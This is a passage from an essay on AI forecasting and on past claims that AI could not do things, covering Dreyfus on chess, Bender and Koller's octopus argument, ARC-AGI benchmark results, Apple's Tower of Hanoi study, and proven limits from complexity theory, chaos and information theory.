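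Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are reacting too strongly. METR's measurement of progress towards automating AI research doesn't show that an automated researcher could quickly master everything else, because in other fields it might have to wait for data that nobody has collected. Tadepalli also suspects that some of the speed-up came from companies running more experiments on more chips. If so, AI contributed less to the speed-up than METR guessed, and the process is less self-reinforcing.

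Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, is also more cautious. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would set off rapid self-improvement and surpass every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. In the spring, the LEAP panel's median expert had given an even later date, 2050, for an AI that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every desk job at a reasonable cost. The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones, and automating AI research is a much smaller achievement than automating all work.

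We can't use forecasters' past accuracy to decide whose long-term predictions to believe. In the 2022 tournament, people's scores on the short-term questions were almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. Lifland and Erdil could agree on next year's benchmark scores while their long-term forecasts differed by more than a decade, because Erdil considers high scores much weaker evidence than Lifland does that AI is close to doing people's jobs.

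## Claims that a capability was out of reach, and limits that can be proved

Forecasters who give dates and probabilities can find out how often they were wrong. Many critics of AI have instead predicted that a method could never do something, or couldn't do it without a new idea. They usually give a reason, so we can check the reason as well as the outcome.

### Too many moves to consider

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, that digital computers would make only limited progress at games as complex as chess. No program could then play chess even at amateur level. Dreyfus wrote that "the boundary is near" and argued that major advances would need an entirely different sort of machine.

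Dreyfus accepted that a computer could in principle work through every possible game, but objected that the number of possibilities grows exponentially. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking eight moves ahead, counting both sides, means about 2 trillion positions. A program therefore has to ignore most moves, and Dreyfus thought it could not choose well which ones. To judge whether a piece is in danger, for example, it has to know who is attacking and whether a forced checkmate is coming, but those judgements depend on which pieces are in danger. He thought people avoid this circularity because they can leave an idea vague until a decision requires more precision.

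*The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) recounts how Dreyfus, who called himself a rank amateur, lost to a program by Richard Greenblatt in 1967. Thirty years later, faster chips and better search enabled IBM's Deep Blue, which examined up to 200 million positions a second, to beat the world champion. Programmers had found that they could skip any line of play that couldn't change the program's choice, which in the best case cuts the 2 trillion positions to about 3 million without any judgement about danger. The program also didn't need a subtle definition of danger, because it could play out the captures and check the result.

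Dreyfus had good reason to doubt Herbert Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion within ten years, and exponential growth is a real obstacle. But he wrongly assumed that a program had to overcome it the way people do. The MIT computer scientist Seymour Papert objected in his 1968 reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, that failing to imagine an algorithm is no reason to think none exists. Papert also mocked Dreyfus for suggesting that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 table tennis matches against people of varying skill.

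### What text leaves out

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a model trained only to predict text "cannot in principle" learn what the text means, because the training data lacks the necessary information. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually involves something outside language.

They illustrated this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, although it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. It manages small talk, but when the other speaker describes a new coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only offer vague praise. When she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to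 make a weapon from some sticks, it can't help.

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea for help. None of its five replies was useful, and one was to punch the bear and run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They concluded that GPT-2 could not do the sum, and said they would argue the same of "any pure LM", meaning any model trained on text alone.

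The claim about arithmetic was already out of date when the paper appeared in July 2020. OpenAI had announced GPT-3 in May. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, but it added two-digit numbers almost perfectly when the prompt included worked examples. The main change from GPT-2 was scale. *The Scaling Hypothesis* attributes part of GPT-3's remaining trouble with arithmetic to how it split numbers into tokens.

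Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but they are a weaker test of the argument because developers also train them on people's ratings and often on images, which Bender and Koller accepted might teach a model some meaning. *To Dissect an Octopus* adds that the scenarios illustrated the argument and were not diagnostic tests, so a good answer about a bear doesn't refute it.

That defence makes the argument less useful for predicting limits. Bender and Koller considered what would follow if models trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as accurately as models trained on translations. They wrote that this would seem to contradict their argument, but that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If any success can be explained in this way, we can't use the argument to predict which tasks a model will fail.

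Yann LeCun made a similar claim about missing information in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so even a far more powerful "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. GPT-4, released 14 months later, could say what happens to the object. Many texts describe similar scenes, such as cups on trays and luggage on carts, and a model can combine them even if no sentence in its training data describes that exact scene. LeCun had underestimated how much a model can learn indirectly from text. GPT-4 had also received post-training and some training on images, so we can't credit its answer to scale alone.

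### Failures on easy questions

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong. One was how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, and GPT-2 gave seventeen. Another was where someone's clothes were after a trip to the dry cleaner's, and GPT-2 gave "my mom's house". Marcus argued from such examples that models of this kind lacked a stable picture of the world and that the field should invest in other approaches.

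That August, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, published 157 tests of GPT-3. OpenAI had refused to give them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests for them, most at two settings. In one test, a thirsty person has accidentally poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying. Marcus and Davis argued that more data would make such models more fluent but not trustworthy.

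Later models answer these questions correctly. Larger training runs and post-training both contributed, and because the questions are public, some models may have seen the answers. Researchers can check for this by writing new questions of the same kind, and current models rarely fail those either. The complaint about trustworthiness has held up better, since models that prove theorems still sometimes give wrong answers with full confidence.

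A wrong answer to one prompt is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a different prompt might bring it out. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues more broadly that a list of GPT-3's failures couldn't show which ones its successors would share. Its reason is that many weaknesses of small networks, which researchers had long believed called for more complicated designs, disappeared when developers trained a simple design on more data with more compute.

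### Tests designed to stay hard

ARC Prize, the organisation behind François Chollet's ARC puzzles, builds tests from tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. ARC Prize (2024) described its million-dollar competition as a way to find out whether artificial general intelligence needs new ideas. The test has had three versions so far.

| Version | What the solver faces | Early result | Later result |
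|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2019 | Grid puzzles, each with a new rule | 33%, the record before the 2024 competition | 55.5% in the 2024 competition; 87.5% for OpenAI's o3 |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | Harder grid puzzles | 24%, the winner in 2025 | 91.25%, the winner in 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | Games with no instructions | 0.51% at launch | 81.2% in the standard setup; 100% with extra software |

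*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry, which scored 24 percent, needed only 20 cents' worth of computing per puzzle. After that contest, ARC Prize called the second version "undefeated", and ARC Prize (2025) still maintained that general intelligence would need new ideas. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent in December 2026, and he credits symbolic reasoning and methods that adapt a system to each puzzle as it works. One network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard. New methods therefore mattered a great deal, which partly supports ARC Prize's view, but they arrived within a year.

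The third version tests whether a system can learn by trying things. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, but no rules and no goal. The score compares the number of actions the system takes with the number people take. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all the games. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. They abandoned correct ideas about a game or kept wrong ones.

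Scores depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 improved when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long history. Zeng and colleagues had unchanged models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened, and plan with it. They reported a score of about 99 percent on the public games, which is somewhat inflated because they reran the low-scoring games with another model and kept the better score.

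The models themselves also improved. In the standard setup, the best confirmed score was 7.78 percent in July 2026, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9 percent. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more actions than people even when it solved a game. In one run with that harness, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize calls this a step change but doesn't consider Astra generally intelligent, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals. OpenAI hasn't published enough about Astra's training for outsiders to tell how much scale contributed.

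In November 2024, the leading mathematician Terence Tao made a more cautious prediction about FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems. He expected the ones he had seen to resist AI for at least several years because there was too little data, with perhaps a dozen papers relevant to a given problem. A month later, o3 solved about a quarter of the collection. That result alone didn't prove him wrong, because he had commented on some of the harder problems and the collection also contained easier ones. By late 2026, however, AI had proved theorems that no one had proved before, including the Riemann hypothesis. Reinforcement learning and much longer reasoning had made the shortage of relevant papers less of an obstacle than he expected.

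### Puzzles with very long answers

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen.

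The models' accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, and giving the models the correct algorithm didn't prevent this. They also began to reason less as the puzzles became very hard, although they had room to write more. The Apple team suggested that such models might face fundamental barriers to reasoning that generalises.

Alex Lawsen, who wrote a reply with the help of Anthropic's Claude, pointed out that some of these puzzles were impossible to complete under the test conditions. At ten tokens a move, a fifteen-disc solution takes over 300,000 tokens, several times what the models could output. Some puzzles about ferrying people across a river had no solution, yet the Apple team marked the models as failing them. When Lawsen asked models to write a short program that prints the moves, instead of listing every move, they could do it.

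Output limits can't explain all the failures, because a ten-disc solution needs only about 10,000 tokens. A Spanish team repeated the experiments and found that models still had trouble at around eight discs, although they easily solved river crossings with over 100 pairs of people once the puzzles were solvable. In November 2025 researchers at the company Cognizant split a 20-disc puzzle into single moves and chose each move by a vote across several calls to a small model. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The Apple team had found a real weakness in models' ability to write out a very long answer in one attempt, but ordinary software could get around it.

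### Weaknesses that remained in 2026

Some weaknesses have shrunk but not disappeared. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems whose known solutions were at most 12 pages long. Thirty experts graded the answers. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, and a system called ProofCouncil, which runs Astra inside a more elaborate harness, solved nine for $1,888.

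The proofs were better than the writing. Only four of Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately, and ProofCouncil raised this to seven. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition. First Proof deducted points for wrong answers to encourage systems to leave a problem blank when they couldn't solve it. The one system built on an open-weight model made major errors on every problem.

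Prose is another example. The Intrinsic Perspective argued earlier in 2026 that AI writing was still recognisably poor about five years after models first produced passable text. Exposition and prose can't be checked automatically as formal proofs can, so developers can't easily reward good work in training. That may explain why these weaknesses have lasted, but it isn't a reason to think they are permanent. The same essay said that AI couldn't play a simple unfamiliar video game without special software and human help. A few months later, Astra solved most of ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup.

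Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra still scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it had to decide for itself which notes to keep, at 70.3 percent compared with 100 percent when software preserved its reasoning. Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 97.5 to 49.8 percent. The software removes the problem for someone who only wants the game solved, but the lower score is the relevant one for judging how well a model manages its own memory.

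### Why failed claims give no error rate

The claims by Dreyfus and LeCun are famous partly because they failed, so these examples don't show that people who claim limits are nearly always wrong. When a model still can't do what a critic said it couldn't, the claim gets much less attention.

Suppose critics make 200 claims that AI won't do something within five years, and 150 turn out to be right. A website collects 40 of the 50 wrong claims, because they are entertaining, and only five of the right ones. Its readers see a failure rate of 89 percent (40 of 45), when the true rate is 25 percent (50 of 200).

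Claims without a deadline distort the record further. A single success refutes the claim that a language model will never do something, but no amount of waiting can confirm it, so a list of such claims can only accumulate refutations. Benchmarks have a related problem, because designers choose tasks that current models fail and replace them once models succeed. A low score on a new benchmark is partly a result of that choice and is weak evidence of how long the difficulty will last.

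To estimate how often claims that a capability is out of reach turn out to be wrong, someone would have to record every claim in advance, with a deadline and a clear test, and then count the ones that held as well as the ones that failed. Marcus and Davis did part of this when they published all 157 results and labelled the successes, instead of showing only the funniest failures. But they chose the questions themselves, so we can't use their success rate to estimate how often GPT-3 failed in ordinary use.

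### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Mathematicians have proved some limits on computation and prediction. Each proof rests on assumptions and covers a precisely defined task, so we have to check whether a practical dispute is about that task.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and it passes the text through each layer once to produce a token. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that this limits what it can compute without writing down intermediate steps. They assumed that the number of digits the network uses to store each number grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Under that assumption, a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those a circuit of fixed depth can solve when it can become much wider as the input grows.

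Tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles is probably outside this class. Each shuffle rearranges the result of the one before, and most computer scientists believe that no circuit of fixed depth can handle every length, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, any transformer that has to answer immediately will fail on some long enough series.

Writing out the steps removes this limit. After each shuffle, the model can write down where the cups are and use that text as input for its next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if the number of written steps can grow as a polynomial of the input's length, such as its square, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. These results concern what some setting of the parameters could do, and training might not find that setting.

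Even in one pass, the limit may lie far beyond the lengths people argue about. A network can combine shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one result is left. A thousand shuffles need only 10 rounds, and a million need 20. A model with 100 layers might have room for that, so the theorem doesn't explain why such a model would lose track after 20 shuffles.

### Problems that grow faster than computers

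Other limits apply to every computer. Many scheduling and routing problems are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for a huge family of problems. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows only as a polynomial of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

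A program that tries every combination of yes-or-no choices must do twice as much work for each extra choice. A million times more compute would let it handle only about 20 more choices, and a trillion times more would add about 40. The enormous training budgets in Kokotajlo's thought experiment would therefore help very little with this kind of search.

But NP-hardness concerns methods that find an exact answer to every case, including the hardest. Delivery companies need only good routes for the towns they serve. In 2006 researchers found the shortest tour through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest, although finding such tours is NP-hard in general. NP-hardness limits people as well as machines, so it is no reason to expect AI to stop at human level.

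In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved, without assuming P ≠ NP, that perfect chess play on boards of any size takes exponential time. This confirms Dreyfus's worry in a precise form. But the proof has no bearing on whether a computer can beat a person on an ordinary board, because even the human champion doesn't play perfectly.

### Chaos and missing information

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ₀ and the largest acceptable error is Δ, a forecast remains useful for about

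T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

where λ is the rate at which errors grow. Suppose errors double every two days. Measurements that are twice as precise then extend the forecast by only two days, and measurements a thousand times as precise extend it by about 20. The real atmosphere is probably worse, because errors in small eddies grow much faster and spread to larger ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this puts a limit of roughly two weeks on detailed forecasts, however good the instruments.

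More compute can't remove errors in the measurements, but it can improve forecasts that fall short of the limit. DeepMind's GraphCast did this in 2023, when it beat a leading physics-based system on most measures up to ten days ahead. Chaos also doesn't prevent useful predictions of averages, such as next July's typical temperature, or control of a system that someone can keep observing and correcting.

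Missing information sets a stricter limit. Suppose X is a fact, Y is the data about it, and Z is anything a computer works out from Y alone. Information theory gives

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No calculation can therefore add information about X that the data didn't contain. If someone encrypts a message with a random secret key as long as the message and uses the key only once, the encrypted text reveals nothing about the message except its length. A model with a trillion times more compute would do no better than a child at decoding it.

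The theorem assumes that the computer has no other source of information, such as a stolen key, which would break the code immediately. Bender and Koller's argument resembles this theorem. It is convincing for an octopus that hears only small talk, but a model that reads billions of pages has much more to work with. Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on Java programs without any record of what the programs do. A colleague pointed out that real collections of code contain tests listing inputs and expected outputs. Bender and Koller accepted that a model might learn from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. Later models learned to work with such tests without being specially equipped to do so.

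### Judging a claimed limit

Anyone who claims that AI can't do something should be able to name the mechanism that prevents it. We can then ask whether that mechanism would survive more compute, other data or outside tools. Someone who says only that no model has solved the problem yet hasn't named a mechanism. Tao did name one, a shortage of relevant papers, but better training and longer reasoning weakened that obstacle. The mechanism also has to apply to the exact task in dispute, so a proof about playing chess perfectly doesn't settle a dispute about winning at chess.

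This test is most useful for claims that are still open. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version of its benchmark in early 2027, aimed at what it calls the invention gap, the difference between creating new ideas and applying known ones. If models fail it at first, that will show a current weakness. To treat that weakness as a lasting limit, we would need to explain why neither larger models nor practice at research could remove it.

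A reader of the essay in The Intrinsic Perspective proposed the more precise limit that no amount of intelligence lets anyone skip real-world experiments. If a set of data can't distinguish between two theories, analysing it with more compute won't supply the missing information. A model might find that information in old measurements that nobody had analysed in the right way, or collect it if given access to a laboratory, but a drug trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years. This limits how fast some sciences can advance, but it doesn't imply that people will remain better than AI at choosing the experiments or interpreting the results.
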